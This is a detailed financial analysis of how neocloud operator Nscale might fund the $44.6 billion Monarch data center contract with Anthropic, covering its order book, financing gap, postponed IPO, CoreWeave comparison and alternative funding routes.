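Nscale says it must raise at least $30 billion more to build the data center it has promised to Anthropic. When it filed in September 2026, nobody had made a binding commitment to provide that money. Its other undelivered contracts could require another $30 billion to $45 billion, judging by the cost of similar capacity. At the end of September, Nscale had about $3.6 billion in cash and perhaps $3 billion to $4 billion of loans it had arranged but not yet drawn.

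### What is in the order book

EconoTimes reported the December and August figures below from the September filing, and Dina reported the November figures from the amendment. The middle column is the difference between the other two.

| Total contract value, in $ billions | Active | Not yet delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 0.5 | 37.5 | 38.0 |
| 31 August 2026 | 2.6 | 100.8 | 103.4 |
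| 12 November 2026 | 6.4 | 99.4 | 105.8 |

The undelivered part shrank slightly between August and November because the active part grew by $3.8 billion while the total grew by $2.4 billion.

Nscale may have signed more new business in those weeks than the $2.4 billion increase in the total. In October, Microsoft canceled its contract for the Loughton site in England. Nscale had planned 23,040 GPUs there, about 12% of the 200,000 it had promised Microsoft. The whole deal was reportedly worth $24 billion, so Loughton's share may have been about $2.8 billion. If Nscale subtracted that from the total, it must have signed about $5 billion of other contracts to produce the increase.

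Two customers account for most of the order book.

| Customer | Contract value at 31 August 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $44.6 billion | 43% |
| Microsoft | About $43.8 billion | 42% |
| All others | About $15.0 billion | 15% |

Microsoft's contracts carry less risk for Nscale than Anthropic's, though they are worth almost the same. 李's *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reading of the September filing, reports that Microsoft has signed several agreements since late 2025, running until 2033. They cover sites in several countries, so Nscale can lose one and keep the rest, whereas the whole Anthropic project depends on one building in West Virginia.

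Nscale's largest customer accounted for 52% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 73% in 2025. But if Nscale fulfilled all its signed contracts, Anthropic would provide about 41% of annual revenue, and Microsoft would probably provide a similar share.

Other neoclouds also depend on a few customers, because only companies as large as Microsoft or Meta rent chips by the tens of thousands. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft and Meta together provided about half of Nebius's, according to Bloomberg estimates that 李 cites.

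### The Anthropic contract

Nscale first planned the Monarch campus for Microsoft. In March 2026, the two companies signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 gigawatts, the campus's entire first phase. Microsoft withdrew in the summer, and on 26 August Anthropic agreed to rent about a third of that capacity.

Aker, a listed shareholder in Nscale, announced a contract worth roughly $45 billion without naming the customer, and Reuters then identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*. Nscale's September filing confirmed the name and gave a maximum value of $44.6 billion. *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale* (Resvoll, 2026) reported that Anthropic's own IPO prospectus, published in October, also describes extensive commitments to Nscale.

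Anthropic's contract with Nscale lasts six years and covers about 460 megawatts, roughly what 345,000 American homes draw at any one time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Anthropic would take the first of three planned buildings, where Vera Rubin chips would start coming online in late 2027.

Anthropic has rented less computing capacity than some reports suggest. 李 describes the agreement as part of an 8-gigawatt data center whose first 2 gigawatts will open in 2028, but 8 gigawatts is the long-term potential of the whole campus, and 2 gigawatts is the planned output of its gas generators.

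Anthropic would pay far more per chip than Nscale's customers pay now. The plan for Microsoft had about 430,000 GPUs in 1.35 gigawatts, and at that density Anthropic's 460 megawatts would hold about 147,000. Spread over six years, $44.6 billion is about $5.80 per GPU per hour, compared with roughly $3 for the chips Nscale had running in the third quarter. Vera Rubin chips are newer and more powerful, but they also cost more to buy.

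Nscale has no known signed customer for the other two buildings, though it was discussing another 460 megawatts with Anthropic in October. If those talks fail, Nscale could end up with a power plant much larger than its only tenant needs, unless it builds the plant in stages.

### At least $30 billion more

Nscale expects to raise the $30 billion through a mix of debt and equity, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026). That is more than Anthropic's proportional share of the first phase, which is about $24 billion. This share is a third of the roughly $71 billion that planning documents estimate for all three buildings, the power plant and the chips.

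The most likely reason is that the first building needs infrastructure that the others will share. According to those documents, chips make up $47 billion of the $71 billion, so Anthropic's chips would cost about $16 billion. If Nscale also had to pay for everything else on the campus before Anthropic moved in, the total would be $40 billion. The $30 billion minimum is between those two totals, which would make sense if Nscale had to build more than a third of the shared infrastructure up front. Higher chip prices or interest during construction could also explain part of the difference.

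Nscale raised $2.36 billion from convertible notes a week after the September filing. EconoTimes noted that the company did not say whether any of the money was for the Anthropic project. Even the full $3.36 billion, which includes Nvidia's later payment, would cover only 11% of the minimum.

Nscale also needs money to fulfill its contracts with customers other than Anthropic. At the end of August, those contracts included about 855 megawatts of capacity that it had not yet delivered. At Monarch's prices, the servers alone would cost about $30 billion. If Nscale also had to pay for the buildings and power plants, the total would be about $45 billion. The lower figure is probably closer, because landlords provide the buildings at several sites.

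Nscale has already paid part of this cost. By the end of September, it had raised about $8.8 billion from investors and lenders and still held $3.6 billion of it, so it had spent about $5.2 billion. Because that total includes its losses and the data centers already running, it could reduce the bill for the other sites by a few billion dollars at most.

### What Nscale says about 2027

Nscale had previously said that its resources would last at least 12 months, but in November it said it would need additional financing in 2027, 东方财富网 reported. *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung* (Dobler, 2026) also reported that Nscale needs more financing for 2027. Nscale's more general statement in the November amendment, "We will require additional capital to fund our business and support our growth", could apply to most fast-growing companies.

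Nscale had received $2.36 billion only weeks before, which should have made its cash last longer. Either it now planned to spend more over the next year, or it expected to receive less.

Nscale can delay projects, and most of the spending on Monarch's chips would come shortly before they are installed, so the company isn't necessarily about to run out of cash. But long delays would put the Anthropic contract at risk.

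To save money, Nscale's chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the IPO is complete, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a story that 东方财富网 summarized. If Nscale hired 500 fewer people as a result, at $200,000 a year each, it would save $100 million a year, or 0.3% of what the Anthropic project needs.

### What happens if the money or the building is late

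Anthropic can terminate the Monarch contract if Nscale fails to get financing or to bring the project into service on time, according to 东方财富网's account of the filing. Once the chips are running, Nscale must also meet strict availability standards, and Anthropic may be able to end the contract if it does not, 李 reported.

The financing condition makes it harder to raise the money. Lenders will want to know that Anthropic is committed before they lend, but Anthropic can leave if the lenders don't commit. Large construction projects often have this problem, and the parties usually solve it by all signing at about the same time. That requires Nscale to have its own share of the money ready.

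If Nscale were late, Anthropic would have reasons both to wait and to leave. Data Centre Review noted that Anthropic was so short of computing power earlier in 2026 that it tightened usage limits on some Claude services, so it would be reluctant to give up 460 megawatts. But it has many other suppliers. The Next Web listed a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack and a $45 billion deal with SpaceX. If one of them had chips ready when Nscale did not, Anthropic could move the work there.

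Nscale could also lose deposits. Dobler reported that the prospectus covers orders for the Anthropic project, and those orders may have required deposits. For $16 billion of chips, a 10% deposit would be $1.6 billion and a 20% deposit would be $3.2 billion, almost all the cash Nscale had at the end of September. If Anthropic left, Nscale could try to use the chips at another site or sell its place in the queue. That would be easy during a chip shortage but hard in a slump. Custom-built equipment, such as cooling systems designed for one building, would be harder to reuse.

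Customers in contracts like this often receive credits or damages for late delivery, as well as the right to leave. It is unclear whether Nscale would owe Anthropic credits or damages.

The worst time for Nscale to lose Anthropic would be after it had installed the chips. If Nscale then rented out all 147,000 at its current average of about $3 an hour each, it would take in about $3.9 billion a year, roughly half of what Anthropic had agreed to pay. It would still owe its lenders the same amount.

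### The contract Nscale lost at Loughton

Microsoft's cancellation at Loughton shows that a delay can end a contract. Nscale had planned to install the GPUs by the first quarter of 2027, but grid officials told the company that the site would not get enough power until the 2030s. Microsoft then terminated the agreement, according to a Telegraph report summarized in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026). Nscale said that its other Microsoft contracts were unaffected and that it was looking for other power sources for the site.

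Monarch would generate its own electricity, so it cannot fail in quite the same way, but it has other risks. Nscale must install and run hundreds of gas engines, and it has little experience building at this scale. Wheatley wrote that one of Nscale's Norwegian sites has reportedly had cooling system leaks, trouble with regulators and a fire.

Nscale has also found new customers when others left. OpenAI withdrew from its projects in Norway and the UK in April 2026. Microsoft took over the Norwegian project, and Google planned to replace OpenAI in the UK, 李 reported. At Monarch, Anthropic replaced Microsoft within months. Nscale had power or a credible plan for it in Norway and West Virginia, but neither at Loughton. Having a site with electricity seems to matter more to Nscale than which customer signs the contract, at least while computing power is scarce.

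### Could Anthropic's payments cover the cost?

Anthropic would pay $44.6 billion over six years, or about $7.4 billion a year. At that rate, its payments would take about four years to reach $30 billion, before subtracting what Nscale spends on power, staff, interest and tax.

Electricity would be a small part of the running costs. If it cost $60 per megawatt-hour to generate, 460 megawatts running all year would cost about $240 million, or 3% of what Anthropic paid. Nscale would also pay for cooling, repairs, spare parts, insurance, network connections and staff, but not rent on a building it owned.

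The table shows how many years of payments it would take to recover the cost, ignoring interest and tax. The 75% column uses the profit margin implied by the figures Nscale has shown investors.

| Cost of the project | Nscale keeps 100% of payments | Keeps 85% | Keeps 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 4.0 years | 4.7 years | 5.4 years |
| $35 billion | 4.7 years | 5.5 years | 6.3 years |
| $40 billion | 5.4 years | 6.3 years | 7.2 years |

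At a cost of $30 billion, Nscale would recover its money within the six years even at a 75% margin, with about $3.5 billion left over. That is far less than the interest it would owe if it borrowed the $30 billion at 8%. Repaying that loan in equal yearly installments over six years would take $6.5 billion a year, and Nscale would have only $5.6 billion.

The $44.6 billion is also a maximum. If Anthropic paid 80% of it, Nscale would keep about $26.8 billion at a 75% margin, less than it had spent.

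The result improves if the site keeps some of its value. After six years, the chips may be nearly worthless, but Nscale would still own a building with its own power supply. About $14 billion of the $30 billion would go on things other than chips. The next table assumes that Nscale spends the full $30 billion at the start and keeps $5.6 billion at the end of each year.

| Value of the site after six years | Yearly return on $30 billion, before tax |
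|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% |
| $7 billion | 8% |
| $14 billion | 12% |

If Nscale's capital costs 10% a year, the site would have to be worth about $10 billion at the end of the contract for the project to break even. Whether the contract is profitable therefore depends heavily on who wants to rent the building in 2034, which nobody can know now. A good power supply may well still be valuable then, but gas engines that have run continuously for six years will be worth less than new ones.

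### What a later start would cost

A late start would not necessarily reduce the total Anthropic pays, because the six-year term in one of its agreements starts only when Anthropic accepts the capacity. Unless Anthropic ended that agreement, a six-month delay would make the payments start six months later but would not shorten the term.

Nscale would have to pay its investors and lenders in the meantime. The table assumes that it has already spent all $30 billion and that the money costs 10% a year.

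| Delay | Extra financing cost | Payments that arrive late |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.75 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 6 months | $1.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 12 months | $3.0 billion | $7.4 billion |

A year's delay would use up most of the $3.5 billion surplus in the 75% case, even if the site cost exactly $30 billion. The delay would cost less if Nscale had not yet bought the chips, since they make up about half the spending. Nscale therefore has good reason to order the chips as late as it can, but if it waits too long, a shortage could make it miss the deadline.

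If Nscale opened the building in stages, with Anthropic accepting the first batch in late 2027 and the last in mid-2028, the early payments could cover some of the interest while Nscale finished construction. But Nscale would not have received a full year of payments for the whole building until mid-2029.

### The profit figures shown to investors

Nscale showed potential investors figures of about $18.1 billion in revenue and $13.6 billion in adjusted profit a year, which assume that it fulfills every contract it has signed, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized The Next Web's report. Nscale called the figures illustrative, so they are not a forecast.

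The annual revenue figure of $18.1 billion is about 27 times Nscale's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Nscale could reach it only if nearly all the contracts were running at once. Monarch will not be fully open before 2028 even if everything goes to plan, so 2029 is probably the earliest full year in which that could happen.

The $13.6 billion probably leaves out depreciation and interest, so shareholders would earn less than that. Servers for all 1,370 megawatts would cost about $47.7 billion at Monarch's prices. Depreciating them over five years would subtract about $9.5 billion a year, leaving $4.1 billion. Over six years, it would subtract about $8.0 billion a year, leaving $5.6 billion.

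Interest on $40 billion of debt at 8% would take most of what remained, starting at $3.2 billion a year. That would leave Nscale between $0.9 billion and $2.4 billion before tax and before depreciation on its buildings and engines. On these assumptions Nscale could make a profit, but it would be small for a company with $18 billion of revenue, and a few months of delay could wipe out a year's profit.

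The 75% margin is also unproven. Higher prices per chip and fuller sites should help a great deal, and Nscale would pay no rent at Monarch, but it has not yet run a data center even a tenth of Monarch's size for a full year.

### Are the contracts enough to raise the money?

On the optimistic view, take-or-pay contracts solve most of the funding problem. Lenders can rely on predictable income from a customer that has to pay for six years, and Nscale has already obtained investment-grade ratings for two loans this way. Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, should be able to afford $7.4 billion a year if it can keep raising money or earn enough.

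Skeptics point out that most of Nscale's order book is for data centers it has yet to build. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* called the company "puny" while acknowledging its rapid growth. According to 李, Redburn, a research firm owned by Rothschild & Co., said that neoclouds in general have high rental costs and rely heavily on debt, so their revenue can grow only as fast as they can raise money. Each new contract therefore adds to what such a company must spend.

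Lenders could finance about $20 billion of the Anthropic project if Nscale's margin is 75%, or about $22.5 billion if it is 85%. These estimates are based on an 8% interest rate, full repayment within the six-year contract, and a requirement that Nscale's yearly income from the project be 1.3 times its loan payments, to leave room for problems. Lenders might offer more if they were willing to wait longer for repayment of the part secured by the building and power plant.

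On these assumptions, Nscale could borrow about two thirds of the project's cost against the contract, a large sum for a company that had $137.4 million of debt in June. It would still have to raise about $10 billion from shareholders or through riskier debt, about three times everything it had raised by selling shares up to March 2026. More customer contracts would not fill that gap, because each new site would need its own equity.

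Lenders would also look closely at Anthropic's other commitments. Wallstreetcn reported in September that Anthropic had signed up for $517 billion of computing power in 11 months. The Nscale contract is about 9% of that. If Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly than it expected, it would have trouble paying many suppliers, who would all be trying to rent out their chips to other customers at the same time.

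Equity is the harder part to raise, and it became harder in the autumn. Investors sold CoreWeave and Nebius shares heavily in November, Eastmoney reported, and in early December both stocks were still far below their earlier highs. Nscale would have to sell shares to many of the same investors. Reporters expected the IPO to raise about $3 billion, which would cover less than a third of the $10 billion even if Nscale spent all the proceeds on Monarch.

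## What will the IPO money pay for?

Nscale has not said publicly how it would divide the IPO money among projects. In its September filing, it said it would use the proceeds for general corporate purposes, which could cover almost anything. Bloomberg reported that the company aimed to raise up to $3 billion, a tenth of what it needs for the Anthropic data center alone. Lenders could add several times that amount. Nscale has reportedly postponed the IPO until 2027.

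### What the filing commits Nscale to

Nscale's stated uses for the IPO money include data center projects, technology development, working capital and operating expenses, according to a sentence Rijo quotes from the September filing. Working capital covers the gap between paying bills and collecting from customers. In that sentence, Nscale does not name a site, a loan it would repay or a company it would buy. The description is broad enough that Nscale could put all the money into Monarch or spend all of it on rent and wages elsewhere.

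SEC rules require a company to give the approximate amount it intends to spend on each main purpose, or to state that it has no specific plan and explain why it is selling shares. If it intends to use a large part of the money to repay debt, it must also give the debt's interest rate and maturity. Companies often fill in the amounts when they add a price range, so Nscale could still be more specific in a later amendment.

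Even if Nscale earmarked $1 billion of the proceeds for Monarch, it could leave total spending on each project unchanged by moving $1 billion of its other cash from Monarch to another project.

Several known costs could use up $3 billion before Nscale spent any of it on the Anthropic project.

| Possible use | Approximate cost | Share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Operating losses for a year, at the average rate for January to September 2026 | $1.1 billion | 37% |
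| Anyscale, if Nscale paid entirely in cash | $1.65 billion | 55% |
| Further investment in Portugal | €695 million | Roughly a quarter |

Data Centre Review reported that the investment in Portugal is for shared infrastructure and a second building of 200 megawatts. The first line overstates the cash Nscale would need because operating losses include depreciation, but Nscale's losses have also been growing.

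Nscale does not expect to pay dividends, according to Rijo. The banks would take their fee before Nscale received the money. At an assumed 3%, the fee would be $90 million of $3 billion. If existing shareholders sold shares in the IPO, they, not Nscale, would receive the money for those shares.

### What Nscale has filed and what the press has reported

The size, valuation and timing of the IPO all come from reporters' sources.

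| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 21 August | Target of up to $3 billion, possibly as soon as September | Press |
| 18 September | Public filing, with no share count or price range | Filing |
| 19 October | Investors suggest a valuation of $16 billion to $19 billion | Press |
| 10 November | Nscale considers waiting until 2027 | Press |
| 12 November | First amendment, still with no share count or price range | Filing |
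| 3 December | IPO postponed to early 2027, with March most likely | Press |

Bloomberg reported the $3 billion target five days before Nscale signed its contract with Anthropic. Nscale was then telling potential investors it had $51 billion of contracted revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Nscale Targets $3 Billion IPO as AI Data Center Demand Soars* (2026). Ten days later the total was $103.4 billion. Nscale may have planned the sale with the Anthropic deal in mind, or the $3 billion target may be out of date.

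In September, newspapers reported a possible valuation for Nscale of up to $35 billion, which looked "heroic" to FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's markets blog, according to The Week's *Nscale's $35bn IPO* (2026). By October, the reported target was about $30 billion, and a group of investors had suggested $16 billion to $19 billion to attract more buyers, 李 reported. One of their reasons was the failure of an IPO planned by Firmus, an Australian company that also builds AI data centers.

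Nscale was still answering SEC comments on its filing and had not begun its roadshow, the meetings where a company and its banks present the shares to investors. A company can start a roadshow 15 days after filing publicly, so Nscale could start on 3 October at the earliest. The banks collect orders during the roadshow, and the company sets the final price at the end, usually the evening before trading starts. The $16 billion to $19 billion range is therefore an early opinion from some investors, none of whom has placed an order at that price.

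The Telegraph reported on 10 November that executives were considering a delay, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports*, 2026). Nscale filed its amendment two days later, so it was still keeping the IPO documents up to date. In December, 东方财富网 cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the date could still change and might even move forward. A company can postpone an IPO without withdrawing its registration statement, and there were no reports by early December that Nscale had withdrawn its statement.

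### How $3 billion could pay for more than $3 billion of building

Lenders usually want shareholders to put money into a project first, because that money absorbs the first losses. Suppose a data center costs $100 million and its value then falls by 25%, to $75 million. Selling it would fully repay lenders who had provided $70 million, but lenders who had provided $80 million would lose $5 million. Lenders will therefore usually lend more when shareholders put in more.

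The table shows what $3 billion from the IPO would support at two assumed ratios of loan to cost.

| | Loans cover 70% of cost | Loans cover 80% of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale's own money | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Loans | $7 billion | $12 billion |
| Total spending | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Nscale's share of a $30 billion project | $9 billion | $6 billion |

At these ratios, $3 billion would support between a third and a half of the Anthropic project. The 70% column is more realistic, since the estimates were that Anthropic's payments could support about $20 billion to $22.5 billion of debt, or 67% to 75% of the cost.

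Nscale also had about $3.6 billion of cash at the end of September. Together with the IPO money, that would cover its $6 billion share at the 80% ratio but fall well short of the $9 billion needed at 70%. In practice, Nscale would have less to contribute because it needs much of the cash for other sites and operating losses.

Nscale might be able to finance the project in stages, putting $3 billion of its own money into the first $10 billion of work. Lenders would have to accept a half-finished site as security unless they knew where the rest of Nscale's share would come from. The first stage would also include most of the power plant and other shared infrastructure, which produce no income until the chips arrive.

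The IPO could also help Nscale borrow by turning its convertible notes into shares, which would remove at least $2.36 billion of debt. People familiar with the plans said a listing would give Nscale access to more kinds of debt, according to 东方财富网. Lending to a listed company is less risky because it has to publish its accounts every quarter and can sell more shares fairly quickly if a project runs over budget.

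### How CoreWeave's IPO compares

CoreWeave is the closest precedent because it also rents out Nvidia chips, borrows heavily and depends on a few large customers. When it went public in March 2025, it was much larger than Nscale is now. The CoreWeave figures below are from its IPO prospectus, except the amount raised, which Data Centre Review reported.

| | CoreWeave | Nscale |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | Nine months to 30 September 2026, preliminary |
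| Revenue | About $1.9 billion | $307.5 million |
| Operating result | Profit of about $324 million | Loss of $837.5 million |
| Net loss | About $863 million | $1.69 billion |
| Debt at the end of the period | About $8 billion | $5.5 billion |
| IPO proceeds | About $1.5 billion | Up to $3 billion, reported target |
| Use of proceeds | Partly to repay debt | General corporate purposes |

Nscale hopes to raise twice as much as CoreWeave did, but it has about a third of the revenue, even if its third-quarter revenue is projected over a full year. CoreWeave also made an operating profit, which means its revenue covered its running costs and depreciation, and its loss came from interest and other financing items. Nscale has not yet shown that it can make an operating profit.

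CoreWeave cut its IPO target from about $4 billion to $2.7 billion as the stock market fell, according to PYMNTS's *Nscale Aims to Raise $2.7 Billion to Build AI Infrastructure*, and ended up raising about $1.5 billion. A proportional cut from $3 billion would leave Nscale with about $1.1 billion. If loans covered 70% of construction costs, that would support less than $4 billion of building.

CoreWeave kept borrowing after its disappointing IPO. In May 2025, two months after listing, it sold $2 billion of unsecured bonds at 9.25% interest, raising more than it had in the IPO. Its total debt more than doubled between the end of 2024 and September 2025. It later obtained the $8.5 billion loan with an investment-grade rating.

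A listing can make it easier for a company to pay for growth without making that growth profitable. At CoreWeave, which is already listed, revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to about $1.36 billion in the third quarter of 2025, while operating profit fell by more than half to about $52 million.

The comparison with CoreWeave partly supports Nscale's view that an IPO makes more borrowing possible. CoreWeave had already borrowed billions before it listed, and it had a record of building and running large sites, so some of its later loans might have been available without an IPO. Nscale's lenders would have to rely more on contracts for data centers that have not been built yet.

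### The fall in AI shares

The November sell-off in CoreWeave and Nebius shares extended beyond neoclouds. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November alone. Investors can buy CoreWeave or Nebius instead of Nscale, so they will usually want to pay less for Nscale when those shares fall.

A lower valuation means that Nscale has to sell more of the company to raise the same sum.

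| Valuation after the IPO | Share of the company sold to raise $3 billion | Money raised by selling 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | 8.6% | $3.5 billion |
| $30 billion | 10.0% | $3.0 billion |
| $19 billion | 15.8% | $1.9 billion |
| $16 billion | 18.8% | $1.6 billion |

At a $16 billion valuation, Nscale would have to sell 56% of the company to raise the full $9 billion that the Anthropic project could require from shareholders. An IPO that large is very unlikely, so Nscale would need several share sales or other investors.

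Shareholders who invested in March at a $14.6 billion valuation could face a loss even if the IPO values Nscale in the range of $16 billion to $19 billion. If that range includes $3 billion of new money and the shares issued for $2.36 billion of convertible notes, the noteholders' shares would be worth about $2.6 billion at the minimum discount of 10%. The other existing shares would then be worth between $10.4 billion and $13.4 billion, less than in March. If the range does not include the new money, they would be worth $3 billion more, and the March investors would at least break even near the top of the range.

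Investors suggested this range before the November sell-off. 东方财富网 repeated it in December, but it is unclear whether anyone had checked that those investors would still pay that much.

Waiting makes sense if Nscale expects prices to recover or its own results to improve. A loss-making company that goes public after mid-February normally has to include audited accounts for the previous year, so investors in a March IPO would probably see Nscale's full 2026 results. These would replace the preliminary estimates, include another quarter of losses, and show whether the sites that opened during the year were earning as much as planned.

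The delay leaves less time for the Anthropic project. If the IPO takes place in March and the first chips are due in late 2027, Nscale will have about nine months to arrange the remaining loans, take delivery of the chips and install them. It would have to pay for much of the construction before the IPO from other sources. A second postponement would be harder to manage, because Anthropic can leave if the financing or construction is late.

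### What Nscale could use instead

**Another private sale** is the most obvious substitute. Nscale raised $2.36 billion from convertible notes in September, so it could try to sell more notes or shares to the same investors. But those investors expected an IPO soon, and any buyers now would know that Nscale needs money in 2027, so they would probably ask for a lower price, a larger discount or repayment ahead of the existing noteholders.

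Nscale could also draw on its existing loans, which had perhaps $3 billion to $4 billion left to borrow at the end of September. Most of that money is tied to other sites. The main exception is the $900 million revolving credit facility, which would cover only 3% of the $30 billion.

**A partner in Monarch** could bring in much more. If Nscale sold 49% of the project to an infrastructure fund and the owners had to put in $9 billion, the fund would contribute about $4.4 billion and Nscale about $4.6 billion. Nscale would give up almost half the profit, but it would not have to sell shares in the whole company at a low price.

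Anthropic could help by paying in advance. One year's payments, about $7.4 billion, would cover most of the $9 billion, but Nscale would then have less contract income later to repay its lenders. Anthropic would lose some protection, because its payments currently depend on delivery. It might agree if it needed the chips badly enough and got a lower price in return. Anthropic could instead buy the servers and rent only the building and power, which would remove about half the cost but also much of Nscale's revenue.

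Cutting costs will not replace the money from the IPO. Nscale's hiring slowdown mainly affects administrative jobs and excludes data center construction, according to 金融界's *Nscale筹备350亿美元IPO 放缓招聘 主要针对后台职能岗位* (2026), so it should not directly delay the sites. Nscale also told employees in November that it would reduce nonessential spending. Its workforce had grown from about 300 to about 1,100 since the start of the year.

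Nscale would save more by postponing projects that have no signed customer, including the other two buildings at Monarch. It could do that without breaking a customer contract.
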